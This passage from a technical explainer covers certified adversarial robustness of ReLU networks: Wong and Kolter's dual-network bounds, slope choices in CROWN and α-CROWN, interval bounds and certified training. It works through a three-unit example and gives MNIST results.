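The formula uses only the unit's own ℓ and u, although the dual network also carries information about the rest of the network. The formula also always allows negative outputs, down to uℓ/(u − ℓ), which is −½ for a unit with bounds of ±1. An adversary in the relaxed problem can exploit such outputs at many units at once.

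### A network with three hidden units

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are both 0 and can each move by ε = 1. It has three hidden units with outputs r, s and t:

- r = max(0, x₁ + x₂),
- s = max(0, x₁ − x₂),
- t = max(0, x₁).

The margin is r + s − t + 0.75.

The example is safe. The sum of two ReLU outputs is always at least the ReLU of their summed inputs, so r + s ≥ max(0, 2x₁) ≥ t. The margin is therefore never below 0.75, and it equals 0.75 at the unperturbed input.

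The dual network has to derive this from the pre-activation bounds, which are −2 and 2 for the first two units and −1 and 1 for the third. All three units are unstable, and u/(u − ℓ) is ½ for each.

If we treat the margin as the network's only output, then c = 1 and the backward pass starts from ν₃ = −1. Multiplying by the output weights 1, 1 and −1 gives

ν̂₂ = (−1, −1, 1).

The adversary wants r and s low and t high. The first two units use their lower lines, with slopes that we can call α and β, and the third uses its upper line, with slope ½:

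ν₂ = (−α, −β, ½).

Now multiply by the transposed input weights. All three units depend on x₁ with weight 1, while x₂ enters the first unit with weight 1 and the second with weight −1. So

ν̂₁ = (½ − α − β, β − α).

The output bias contributes 0.75 to J, and the term −xᵀν̂₁ vanishes because x is zero. The third unit is the only one with a positive ν and contributes ℓν = −½. The total is

J = 0.75 − ½ − ‖ν̂₁‖₁ = 0.25 − |½ − α − β| − |β − α|.

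| Slopes α, β | ν₂ | ν̂₁ | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½, ½ (the fixed slopes) | (−½, −½, ½) | (−½, 0) | −0.25 |
| ¼, ¼ | (−¼, −¼, ½) | (0, 0) | 0.25 |
| 0, 0 | (0, 0, ½) | (½, 0) | −0.25 |
| 1, 0 | (−1, 0, ½) | (−½, −1) | −1.25 |
| 0, 1 | (0, −1, ½) | (−½, 1) | −1.25 |
| 1, 1 | (−1, −1, ½) | (−3/2, 0) | −1.25 |

The fixed slopes give a negative bound, which is too weak to prove that the example is safe. Slopes of ¼ are enough to prove it. No combination of slopes 0 and 1 gives a bound above −0.25.

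The value 0.25 is also the LP bound. The point x = 0, r = 0, s = 0, t = ½ satisfies the triangle constraints and has a margin of 0.25, so the linear program's minimum is at most 0.25. It is also at least 0.25, because J = 0.25 is a valid lower bound on it.

A slope of ¼ works because it makes the inputs cancel. The two lower lines give r + s ≥ ¼(x₁ + x₂) + ¼(x₁ − x₂) = ½x₁, and the upper line gives t ≤ ½x₁ + ½. Subtracting the upper bound from the lower bound cancels x₁ and leaves a margin of at least 0.25 for every input in the box. ν̂₁ = (0, 0) means that the adversary gains nothing by moving either input.

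With the fixed slopes, the lower lines give r + s ≥ x₁ instead. Subtracting the bound on t leaves a margin of at least ½x₁ + 0.25, and the adversary can lower this bound to −0.25 by moving x₁ to −1. If x₂ stays at 0, the relaxed problem has r = s = −½ and t = 0. A ReLU cannot output a negative number, and in the network all three units output 0 at this input, giving a margin of 0.75. With slopes of 0, no relaxed output is negative, but the adversary moves x₁ to 1, where the relaxation allows r and s to stay at 0 even though both are 1 in the network.

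The fixed-slope bound is 1 below the true minimum. Better slopes close half of this gap. No choice of lower slopes can remove the other half, because it comes from the upper side of the third unit's triangle, which allows t = ½ at x = 0.

The slopes don't have to be optimal to give a proof, since if α and β are equal, any value strictly between ⅛ and ⅜ makes J positive. But the best slopes for one rival class may not be the best for another. Suppose a second rival has the margin r + s + 0.75, without the term −t. Then ν̂₁ = (−α − β, β − α). The lower slopes have nothing to cancel, so the best choice is α = β = 0. This gives J = 0.75, the exact minimum, while slopes of ¼ give only 0.25 and the fixed slopes again give −0.25.

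### The same bounds under other names

Several groups arrived at these bounds without using duality, by substituting an upper or a lower line for each ReLU, as in the elementary proof that every slope is valid. Salman and colleagues call this solving the primal greedily, because each substitution picks the worse line for each unit from the sign of its weight alone. With the same lines it gives the same bound as the dual network, so many of the fast verifiers published around 2018 differ mainly in how they set the lower slope:

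| Method | Lower slope at an unstable unit | Region allowed for (ẑ, z) |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter, Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify | u/(u − ℓ) | parallelogram |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 0 or 1, depending on ℓ and u | triangle with one side extended |
| Optimised slopes | any value from 0 to 1, chosen by search | depends on the slope |

Fast-Lin (Weng and colleagues, 2018) requires the upper and lower lines to be parallel. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) point out in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that the affine functions bounding a network output from above and below therefore have the same coefficients and differ only in their constants. This is the linearity of Wong and Kolter's backward pass in another form.

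DeepZ works forwards from the input and uses zonotopes, which are the shapes obtained by stretching, shearing or projecting a box. A parallelogram is a zonotope, and a triangle is not. A zonotope represents each unstable unit's error by a new variable η between −1 and 1. In the three-unit network, the parallelograms are

r = ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½ + ½η₁,

s = ½(x₁ − x₂) + ½ + ½η₂,

t = ½x₁ + ¼ + ¼η₃.

The margin becomes ½x₁ + 1.5 + ½η₁ + ½η₂ − ¼η₃. Its smallest value is 1.5 − ½ − ½ − ½ − ¼ = −0.25, as in the backward pass with fixed slopes.

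The methods still differ in practice. Salman and colleagues note that DeepZ and DeepPoly account for floating-point rounding. A rounding error could lift a bound that should be just below zero to just above it, which would produce a false proof. Neurify adds a branch-and-bound search that can return actual adversarial examples.

CROWN lets the lower slope differ from the upper one. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes its rule for ReLUs as a choice between 0 and 1 that depends on whether u ≥ |ℓ|. The area under the ReLU explains the rule. Between the lower line and the ReLU lies an area of

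½[(1 − α)u² + αℓ²],

which changes linearly with α and is therefore smallest at one end of the range. Slope 1 wins if u is larger than |ℓ|, and slope 0 wins if it is smaller. The formula u/(u − ℓ) minimises the largest error at a unit, while CROWN's rule minimises the total error over the interval.

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues measured the largest perturbation for which each method could prove an example safe. It was up to 26% larger with CROWN's adaptive rule than with Fast-Lin's fixed rule. The researchers could also bound a network of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

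But CROWN's rule also treats each unit separately, and it isn't always better. In the three-unit network, u = |ℓ| for both units with free slopes, so the area is the same for every slope, yet J ranges from −1.25 to 0.25. If the rule breaks the tie by choosing slope 1, J is −1.25, much worse than with the fixed slopes. Adding a tiny positive bias to the two units would force slope 1, with nearly the same result.

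### Choosing the slopes by gradient ascent

J is a computable function of the slopes, so the slopes can be improved by following the gradient, as in training a network's weights. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this in a method now known as α-CROWN. Each step runs the backward pass, computes how J changes with each slope, moves the slopes in the direction that raises J, and clips them to the range from 0 to 1. In the three-unit network, three steps of size ¼ take the slopes from 1 to ¾, then ½, then ¼. J rises from −1.25, the worst bound in the table, to −0.75, then −0.25, then 0.25, which is the LP bound.

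In deeper networks the slopes of different layers multiply one another, so J may not be concave in them, and gradient ascent is not guaranteed in general to reach the best bound. The bound is still valid at every step, so a verifier can stop as soon as it is positive. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) reports that each step requires one full backward pass. In training, this computation would be needed for every example and rival class.

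When ℓ and u are fixed, no choice of slopes gives a tighter bound than the LP. But ℓ and u, the bounds on hidden units, usually come from their own backward passes, which also have slopes to choose. Xu and colleagues optimise all of these slopes together and show that the resulting bound can be tighter than that of an LP with fixed ℓ and u.

For example, suppose that in the three-unit network, r + s − t + 0.75 is the pre-activation of a unit in a second hidden layer instead of the margin. The fixed slopes give this unit a lower bound of −0.25, so the method must treat it as unstable and relax it. Slopes of ¼ give a lower bound of 0.25, which proves that the unit is always on and needs no triangle relaxation. A linear program given ℓ = −0.25 still uses the triangle, however precisely it is solved.

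Optimising the slopes also works well on graphics processors, which can handle many backward passes at once, whereas linear programming solvers run poorly on them. This made optimised slopes attractive for branch-and-bound, where a verifier may need bounds for thousands of subproblems. In 2020 Xu and colleagues reported a speedup of around 30 times over a basic branch-and-bound verifier that solved linear programs, and up to 3 times over the best complete verifiers of the time.

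Leading verifiers now routinely optimise their slopes. α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026. Its developers write, in the reports by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and by Ladner and colleagues, that it adjusts hidden-layer and output bounds jointly by gradient ascent. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, also optimises ReLU slopes in the style of α-CROWN. Third-placed PyRAT uses zonotopes instead, so the older family of relaxations is still competitive when a search refines it.

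A verifier that relies on good slopes alone proves relatively few of the competition's properties. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither yields a proof. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 544 properties in the main track in 2026, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, which adds branching and cutting planes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of branching, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the organisers counted 14 of its answers as incorrect.

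## Bounds on the hidden units, layer by layer

The dual network needs valid limits ℓ and u for every hidden unit before it can bound a margin. Wong and Kolter get these limits from the function J. A hidden layer's pre-activations are the outputs of a shorter network, so J can bound each of them just as it bounds a margin.

If c has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, J is a lower bound on the pre-activation of unit j. Replacing c with −c makes J a lower bound on the negative of the pre-activation, so −J is an upper bound on the pre-activation itself. Wong and Kolter bound a whole layer at once by setting c to the identity matrix I and then to −I, so that J has one entry per unit.

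The bounds have to be computed one layer at a time, starting with the first hidden layer. No ReLU stands between the input and this layer, so the formula for an affine function on a box gives its bounds exactly. With only these bounds, J can be used to bound the second hidden layer, whose bounds are then used for the third, and so on. Each step uses only valid bounds, so the new ones are valid too. Salman and colleagues point out that this recursion can mean millions of subproblems, because practical networks can have millions of units, so each bound has to be quick to compute.

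### Algorithm 1

Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1 finds all the limits in one sweep from the input to the output. It stores the following matrices, each with one column per unit of the layer it is currently bounding:

| Stored term | Rows | Role in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| ν̂₁ | one per input coordinate | effect of the perturbation |
| νⱼ, for each earlier hidden layer j | one per unstable unit in layer j | loss from relaxing those units |
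| γⱼ, for each earlier linear layer j | one | effect of the biases |

The algorithm starts with ν̂₁ = W₁ᵀ and γ₁ = b₁ᵀ. The limits for the first hidden layer are W₁x + b₁ plus or minus ε‖ν̂₁‖₁, where the norm adds up the absolute values in each column. Then, for i = 2, …, k−1, it repeats four steps:

1. Use ℓᵢ and uᵢ to sort the units of layer i into always off, always on and unstable, and form the diagonal matrix Dᵢ with entries 0, 1 and u/(u − ℓ) respectively.
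2. Start the new terms νᵢ = DᵢWᵢᵀ, keeping only the rows of unstable units, and γᵢ = bᵢᵀ.
3. Multiply every older term on the right by DᵢWᵢᵀ, which carries it one layer further.
4. Compute the limits for the next layer from ψ = xᵀν̂₁ + Σⱼ γⱼ:

ℓᵢ₊₁ = ψ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σⱼ₌₂ⁱ Σ_{m in Iⱼ} ℓⱼₘ[−νⱼₘ]₊,

uᵢ₊₁ = ψ + ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ − Σⱼ₌₂ⁱ Σ_{m in Iⱼ} ℓⱼₘ[νⱼₘ]₊.

These formulas are J written out for c = I and c = −I. The stored matrices have the signs for c = −I, so the lower limit contains −ν. Both limits share the centre ψ and the perturbation term, and differ only in which unstable units loosen them. Units with positive entries in ν loosen the upper limit, and those with negative entries loosen the lower limit.

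In the three-unit network, with outputs r, s and t, the first hidden layer has limits of ±2, ±2 and ±1, so D₂ has ½ in every diagonal position. The output weights 1, 1 and −1 give ν₂ = (½, ½, −½), and ν̂₁ becomes (½, 0). The input is zero, so ψ is just the output bias, 0.75. The limits on r + s − t + 0.75 are therefore

ℓ₃ = 0.75 − ½ − 1·½ = −0.25,

u₃ = 0.75 + ½ + 2·½ + 2·½ = 3.25.

The lower limit is the fixed-slope bound from before. The upper limit required only one more sum over the same stored numbers.

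### Why fixed slopes allow reuse

For the units of layer i + 1, ν̂₁ is the product W₁ᵀD₂W₂ᵀ⋯DᵢWᵢᵀ. For the next layer, it is the same product multiplied on the right by Dᵢ₊₁Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ. The dual network is defined backwards, from output to input, but matrix multiplication is associative, so the algorithm can start at the input and extend the product one layer at a time.

This works because the matrices D₂, …, Dᵢ are the same for every later unit. With CROWN's slopes, they depend on the sign of ν̂, which varies with the unit being bounded. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) therefore gives D extra indices for the target layer and unit. The sign is known only during a backward pass, so each new layer needs a new backward pass. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) make the same distinction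 for more general architectures, where a single forward pass is enough if every step of the dual network is linear.

Fast-Lin uses the same slopes and also works layer by layer. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) states that each layer takes about as much computation as the matrix products in ordinary forward propagation, and reports speedups of at least two orders of magnitude over linear-programming methods.

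### What the limits cost

The perturbation term requires the absolute value of every entry of ν̂₁, so the algorithm has to pass one vector through the network for each input coordinate. The relaxation terms require the positive part of every entry of νⱼ, so it also has to pass one vector for each unstable unit, starting from that unit's layer. The biases enter the bound without an absolute value, so they need only one vector per layer.

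Each vector takes roughly as much computation as evaluating the rest of the network once. In a convolutional network with filters of a fixed size, this computation grows in proportion to the number of hidden units. If a constant share of the units is unstable, the number of vectors does too, so the total computation is quadratic in the number of hidden units.

Wong and Kolter's convolutional network for MNIST has 784 inputs and 4,804 hidden units. A single image could therefore need up to 5,588 vectors, whereas ordinary classification needs one. Wong and Kolter call this the least scalable part of their approach. In 2018, training on the bound took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

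How close a network comes to the worst case depends on its training. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, found that more than 95% of the units were unstable in a normally trained network. In the network that Wong and Kolter trained on their bound, few units were unstable in any layer, and about 90% of the units in the last hidden layer were always off. Algorithm 1 does less work on such a network because stable units need no vectors of their own. A method that starts a backward pass from every hidden unit does not save this work.

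Memory can limit the computation before running time does. Wong and colleagues tested the exact computation on a single convolutional layer and ran out of memory on a Titan X graphics card at a little over 50,000 hidden units. They instead estimated the computationally demanding sums with a small number of random vectors. Letting the slopes vary from unit to unit doesn't avoid the problem. Lyu and colleagues report that CROWN needed more than 12 GB to verify one small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset on a four-layer convolutional network, because it keeps a matrix for every pair of layers.

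### How looseness compounds

With fixed slopes, the affine functions that bound a pre-activation from above and below differ by a constant H. Every unstable unit in the earlier layers adds to H the height of its parallelogram, −uℓ/(u − ℓ), multiplied by the absolute value of its entry in ν̂. The true pre-activation lies between the two functions, so each limit is within H of the exact one. Tang (2022) proves this estimate for networks of any depth in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*. In the three-unit network, the heights are 1, 1 and ½, so H = 2.5. The exact range of r + s − t + 0.75 is [0.75, 1.75], and the two limits differ from the exact ones by 1 and 1.5.

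An error from an early layer reaches a late one multiplied by all the weights and slopes in between. Tang calculates this effect for bias-free layers of d units in which every weight equals 1/dᵖ. The error shrinks to zero with depth if p > 1 and, for large enough perturbations, grows without limit if p < 1. The network's true outputs scale by the same factor, d¹⁻ᵖ per layer, so the error relative to them doesn't grow. Tang bounds the hidden units with interval arithmetic here, which makes every unit after the first hidden layer stable, so later layers add no new error.

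Later layers generally add errors, and these compound because loose limits leave more units to relax. For example, if r + s − t + 0.75 feeds a ReLU in a second hidden layer, the algorithm relaxes the unit because its limits are −0.25 and 3.25, even though the unit is always on. The relaxation's parallelogram has a height of about 0.23, which widens the limits of every unit that this one feeds, and some of those may then become unstable.

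### Intervals on the same networks

Interval bounds are a much cheaper way to find ℓ and u. If each output z of one layer lies between a and b, the pre-activations of the next layer lie between

[W]₊a − [W]₋b + bias and [W]₊b − [W]₋a + bias,

where [W]₊ and [W]₋ contain the positive parts of the weights and the sizes of the negative parts. Applying the ReLU to both limits gives a and b for the next layer. The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary forward passes.

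The drawback of interval bounds is that they let each unit take its extreme value regardless of the others. In the three-unit network, they allow r = 2, s = 2 and t = 0 together. No input produces all three, because r = 2 requires the input (1, 1), s = 2 requires (1, −1), and t = 0 requires x₁ ≤ 0.

| Method | Limits on r + s − t + 0.75 | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Exact range | [0.75, 1.75] | 1 |
| Linear program (or best slopes) | [0.25, 2.75] | 2.5 |
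| Fixed slopes | [−0.25, 3.25] | 3.5 |
| Intervals | [−0.25, 4.75] | 5 |

The difference can be very large in deeper networks. Wong and Kolter also computed interval bounds for one of their random networks, with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 units, at ε = 0.05, where the convex outer polytope is close to the true polytope. The first output's true range was [1.81, 1.85], but layerwise intervals gave [−11.68, 13.47], which is more than 500 times as wide and doesn't determine the output's sign. For the second output, the true range was [−1.33, −1.29] and the interval bound was [−16.36, 11.48].

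A rough calculation accounts for these widths. Wong and Kolter drew the weights from a normal distribution with scale 1/√n for n inputs. If that scale is the standard deviation, the average size of a weight between hidden layers is about 0.08, and 100 of them add up to 8. With half the units off, each layer multiplies the interval widths by about 4. The widths start at about 0.11 in the first hidden layer, and four multiplications bring them to 29, close to what Wong and Kolter found. In the real network, positive and negative weights largely cancel. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) also describes interval bounds as weakening exponentially with depth, though most mixed integer programming studies still use them because they are simple.

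Wong and Kolter concluded that such bounds were not particularly useful for robust classification, but later work on training overturned this conclusion. The small ε in their comparison also favoured the dual approach.

### Where intervals are tighter

Wong and Kolter describe the interval method as replacing each unit's relaxation with a larger box. The box contains the triangle relaxation, but not the parallelogram that the fixed slopes produce, because part of the parallelogram lies below zero.

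In the three-unit network, the fixed slopes give r + s ≥ ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) = x₁, which can be as low as −1. Intervals give the exact minimum, 0, because neither output can be negative. Multiplying both weights by any number B changes the difference between these two lower bounds from 1 to B. Tang proves that, similarly, linear bounds that start at the input of a deeper network can be arbitrarily worse than linear bounds that start from intervals at a later layer.

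Interval bounds are linear bounds in which both lines are flat, at the unit's lowest and highest possible outputs. Lyu and colleagues explain that other linear bounds can be looser than these only if one of their lines is worse at some input than the corresponding flat line. Setting the lower slope to 0 at every unstable unit rules this out, and they prove that the resulting bounds are never looser than interval bounds.

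The effect appeared in a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with interval bounds, at ε = 8/255. Interval bounds gave a certified error of 70.10%. CROWN-IBP, a hybrid from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), takes the bounds on the hidden units from intervals and runs one backward pass from the output. With CROWN's usual slopes, the hybrid's certified error was 85.66%, and its average lower bound on the margin was −12.0, against 2.1 for intervals. With lower-bound slopes of 0, its certified error fell to 70.01%. On a normally trained MNIST classifier, however, CROWN's usual slopes mostly gave tighter bounds than slopes of 0.

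### Taking the better of the two

Both methods give valid limits, so a verifier can compute both and keep the larger ℓ and the smaller u for each unit. Tang's general algorithm does this at every layer. For r + s, the fixed slopes give [−1, 3] and intervals give [0, 4], so the combined limits are [0, 3], tighter than either (the exact range is [0, 2]). A ReLU that receives r + s is then always on and needs no relaxation. Computing the intervals as well adds little time. On the MNIST classifier, Lyu and colleagues measured 0.006 seconds per image for intervals and 0.25 for CROWN.

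Current tools still keep both kinds of bound. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, describes α,β-CROWN certificates that contain an interval and a pair of affine bounds for each node.

If every layer uses the tighter limits, the result is never looser than plain interval bounds, but it can be looser than the plain fixed-slope bound. For example, suppose a second hidden layer contains h = max(0, r + s) and passes on v = x₁ + 1, which is never negative. If the output is h − ½v, its true minimum is −½.

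- With limits of −1 and 3 on r + s, the lower slope at h is ¾. The output is at least ¾x₁ − ½(x₁ + 1), which is never below −¾.
- With the improved limits of 0 and 3, h is always on and the slope is 1. The bound becomes x₁ − ½(x₁ + 1), which can reach −1. Intervals also give −1, so taking the better of the two at the output does not help.

The linear program doesn't have this problem, because tighter limits put the new triangle inside the old one, so the program's optimum can't get worse. The problem comes from the fixed slopes for r and s, which still allow r + s to fall to −1. With slopes of ¼ for r and s and the improved limits for h, x₁ cancels and the bound is −½, the true minimum.

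## Training a network on its certified loss

Algorithm 1 computes limits for every hidden unit, so the dual network can bound all the margins of an example. These bounds prove very little about a network trained in the usual way. For one such network, a small MNIST classifier, Wong and Kolter got a certified error of 100% at ε = 0.1. They therefore trained the weights to make the bounds positive.

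### The robust objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the sum of the losses L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the training examples, where yᵢ is the true class and L measures how badly the scores fit it. Robust optimisation replaces each loss with its worst value over the box:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max_{‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(xᵢ + Δ), yᵢ).

The inner maximum is as hard to compute as the verification problem, so every practical method replaces it with an estimate. Adversarial training uses the loss at a perturbation found by an attack, which cannot exceed the true maximum. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, explain that minimising this estimate favours weights for which the attack does poorly, because the estimate is too low there. Training on an upper bound instead tends to favour networks on which the bound is tight, since a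 loose bound overestimates the loss.

### Theorem 2

Wong and Kolter's upper bound requires two properties of the loss:

- Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged.
- Raising a rival's score while the true class's score stays fixed never lowers the loss.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends only on the margins and falls as any of them grows. It equals log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ)), where mⱼ is the true class's margin over rival class j.

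For a true class y, the dual network computes J once for each class j, with c = e_y − eⱼ, where eⱼ has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Stacking these vectors gives the matrix e_y1ᵀ − I, and J becomes a vector with one entry per class. The entry for the true class is zero because c is zero there. Theorem 2 states that

max_{‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + Δ), y) ≤ L(−J_ε(x, g_θ(e_y1ᵀ − I)), y).

The proof starts by subtracting the true class's score from every score, for any allowed Δ. By the first property, this does not change the loss. The scores are now 0 for the true class and −mⱼ for each rival j. Since Jⱼ is a lower bound on mⱼ over the whole box, −mⱼ is at most −Jⱼ. By the second property, raising each rival's entry from −mⱼ to −Jⱼ cannot lower the loss. The resulting loss does not depend on Δ, so it is an upper bound on the maximum loss over the box.

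The right-hand side is the robust loss. In code, −J replaces the network's scores and the rest of training stays the same. For a linear classifier, J is the margin minus ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, so the robust loss is the ordinary loss with an ℓ1 penalty inside it. Earlier work on linear models had already shown this.

### A separate worst case for each rival

The robust loss can exceed the true worst-case loss even if every entry of J is exact, because it uses a separate worst-case perturbation for each rival class. Suppose an affine classifier has a single scalar input x = 0, which can move by up to ε = 1, and its margins over two rivals are 1 + x and 1 − x. The first margin falls to 0 at x = −1 and the second at x = 1. The highest cross-entropy at any allowed x is log(2 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.76, but the robust loss is computed with both margins at 0, which gives log 3 ≈ 1.10.

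This gap affects training but not the certified error, because an example is safe if every margin stays positive, and each margin can be checked separately. The gap also disappears with the hinge loss, which depends only on the smallest margin. Wong and Kolter derived the objective with the hinge loss in the first version of their paper, in 2017, but found cross-entropy more effective.

### Gradients through the limits

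Training requires the derivative of the robust loss with respect to every weight. The weights affect J both through the backward pass and through the limits ℓ and u, which appear in the slopes u/(u − ℓ) and the relaxation terms ℓ[ν]₊. Wong and Kolter differentiate the entire computation, including Algorithm 1, with standard automatic differentiation.

A network with one hidden unit shows the error that comes from treating the pre-activation limits as constants when differentiating the bound. Suppose the input is x = 0 with ε = 1, the pre-activation is wx with w > 0, and the margin is 2 − max(0, wx). The limits are −w and w, and the dual network gives J = 2 − w, the exact minimum. Its derivative with respect to w is −1. If we froze the limits at their current values, the slope would stay at ½ and the relaxation term would not change, so the derivative would be −½, missing the half of w's effect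 that passes through the limits.

Training with the full gradient can also make units stable. Shrinking a unit's incoming weights narrows its interval, and changing its bias can move the interval away from zero. Gradient descent tends to make these changes when they reduce the loss from relaxation.

### Raising ε gradually

On MNIST, Wong and Kolter found that training at ε = 0.1 did not converge from certain random initial weights. These runs all converged when ε started at 0.05 and rose in equal steps to 0.1 over the first 50 of 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set).

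They don't explain in detail why training starts with a smaller ε, but the shape of the loss suggests a reason. A network with all its weights at zero gives every class the same score for any input, so J is zero and the robust loss is log 10 ≈ 2.3 for ten classes. A randomly initialised network has loose bounds at large ε, and its robust loss can be far higher than that. Gradient descent can then easily reduce the loss by shrinking the weights until the output no longer depends on the input. At a smaller ε the bounds are tighter, so the network can learn to tell the classes apart before ε reaches its full value.

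The ε schedule applies only to training. Test results count only at the final ε. In their plots for one dataset, Wong and Kolter compute the certified test error at the final ε throughout training, while the training curves follow the schedule.

### The 2018 experiments

Wong and Kolter first tried the method on 50 randomly labeled points, placed at random in the unit square at least 0.08 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. With ε = 0.03, the boxes around the points do not overlap, so a perfectly robust classifier exists. After ordinary training, the network misclassified parts of some boxes. Training on the bound reached zero certified error, which proves that the network classifies all 50 boxes correctly.

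Wong and Kolter's main test used MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and each pixel allowed to change by at most ε = 0.1. The network had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 100 units and the ten outputs. Each filter covered 4 × 4 positions and moved two positions at a time. They trained the network with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, on batches of 50 images. They attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the loss and moves it back into the box of allowed inputs whenever it leaves.

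| MNIST network, 2018 | Clean error | Error under PGD | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| Training on the robust loss | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |

The robust network has a proof of robustness for 9,418 of the 10,000 test images. PGD succeeds on 411, including the images that the network already gets wrong. The other 171 are undecided, because both the attack and the proof fail on them. Robust training adds 73 mistakes on clean images.

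Training for 100 epochs took about 5 hours on one Titan X graphics card. In the 2017 version of the paper, 20 epochs took 10 hours on a card of the same name. The resulting network had 2.93% clean error and 8.39% certified error. Its training and test errors stayed close, which Wong and Kolter took as a sign that larger networks would do better.

The other three datasets were harder:

| Dataset | Task | ε | Certified error, 2018 |
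|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | small grey images of clothing | 0.1 | 34.53% |
| HAR | human activities from sensor readings | 0.05 | 21.90% |
| SVHN | house numbers in street photographs | 0.01 | 40.67% |

The paper's text gives 42.09% for SVHN, while its table gives 40.67%. By either figure, the method could certify only about 60% of these colour images, even though the adversary could change each pixel by only a tenth as much as on MNIST.

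Errors also rise quickly with ε on MNIST itself. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* lists results for networks with the same architecture, trained on the dual bound at four sizes of perturbation:

| ε | Clean error | Certified error from the dual network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 62.49% |

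(The clean error at ε = 0.1 differs slightly from Wong and Kolter's 1.80%.) Some of this increase is unavoidable, since at ε = 0.5 an adversary could turn every image into the same uniform grey. But clean error also rises to 26%, so training for provable robustness makes the network much less accurate on unaltered images.

### Comparison with semidefinite training

Raghunathan and colleagues independently developed another certified training method at about the same time, but it did not extend to networks with more than one hidden layer. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, their fully connected network with one hidden layer of 500 units had 4.2% clean error and 35% certified error. Wong and Kolter's certified error of 5.82% is much lower, but the difference may partly reflect the choice of network.

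"Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples" bounds the change a perturbation can make to the margin by ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of the margin's gradient anywhere in the box. It lets each ReLU's derivative take any value from 0 to 1, then relaxes the resulting problem to a semidefinite program, which optimises over matrices without negative eigenvalues. Because the program depends only on the weights, one solution per pair of classes works for every image, whereas Wong and Kolter compute new limits for each image.

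For a fairer comparison, Wong and Kolter trained a network with the same 500 units on their own bound, and Raghunathan and colleagues evaluated both networks with both methods:

| Network trained on | Error under PGD | Certified error, semidefinite bound | Certified error, linear-programming bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

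When both methods use the same architecture, Wong and Kolter's lead shrinks from 29 percentage points to 9, and their network does worse against the attack. They also acknowledge that it makes more mistakes on clean images. Most of the 29-point lead therefore seems to come from being able to train a deeper, convolutional network.

Certified training makes a network robust in a form that suits one particular bound, and each bound is also nearly useless on the network trained for the other. Wong and Kolter's bound gives the semidefinite network a certified error of 99%, but *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* later used a mixed integer solver to prove that the network's true error is at most 30.81%. The solver found that on average 298 of the network's 500 units were unstable for each image, and Wong and Kolter's bound has to replace each unstable unit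 with a triangle relaxation. The semidefinite bound allows every derivative from 0 to 1 even when a unit is stable, so it gains nothing from the stable units that Wong and Kolter's training tends to produce.

### What training does to the network

Mixed integer verification needs to know which units are stable, so the same work contains a count for Wong and Kolter's MNIST architecture. It compares a network trained on the dual bound with one trained against PGD, using averages per test image at ε = 0.1:

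| Training | Unstable | Always on | Always off |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the dual bound | 121 | 1,553 | 3,130 |
| Against PGD | 546 | 3,383 | 875 |

Training on the dual bound cuts the number of unstable units by more than three quarters, and most of the stable units are always off. Wong and Kolter found that more than half of the first layer's units are always off, but that more of the second layer's units are always on than always off.

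Training on the certified loss also makes the weights in both convolutional layers sparse, with some filters consisting entirely of zeros. Wong and Kolter attribute this sparsity to the term −ε‖ν̂₁‖₁.

Both changes make the network easier to verify with other methods. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) found that sparse weights alone could turn intractable verification problems into tractable ones, and that making more units stable sped up verification by a further 4 to 13 times. They trained for both properties, which Wong and Kolter's loss produces as a side effect. The mixed integer solver needed 3.5 seconds per image for the network trained on the dual bound and 136 seconds for the one trained against PGD.

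Stable units also make the dual bound much tighter than it is on an untrained network. However, the trained network is heavily regularised, and many of its units are inactive for a given image.

### Flagging possible adversarial inputs

On unlabelled inputs, the method works as a detector that flags every input whose predicted class it cannot certify. Wong and Kolter guarantee that this detector has no false negatives.

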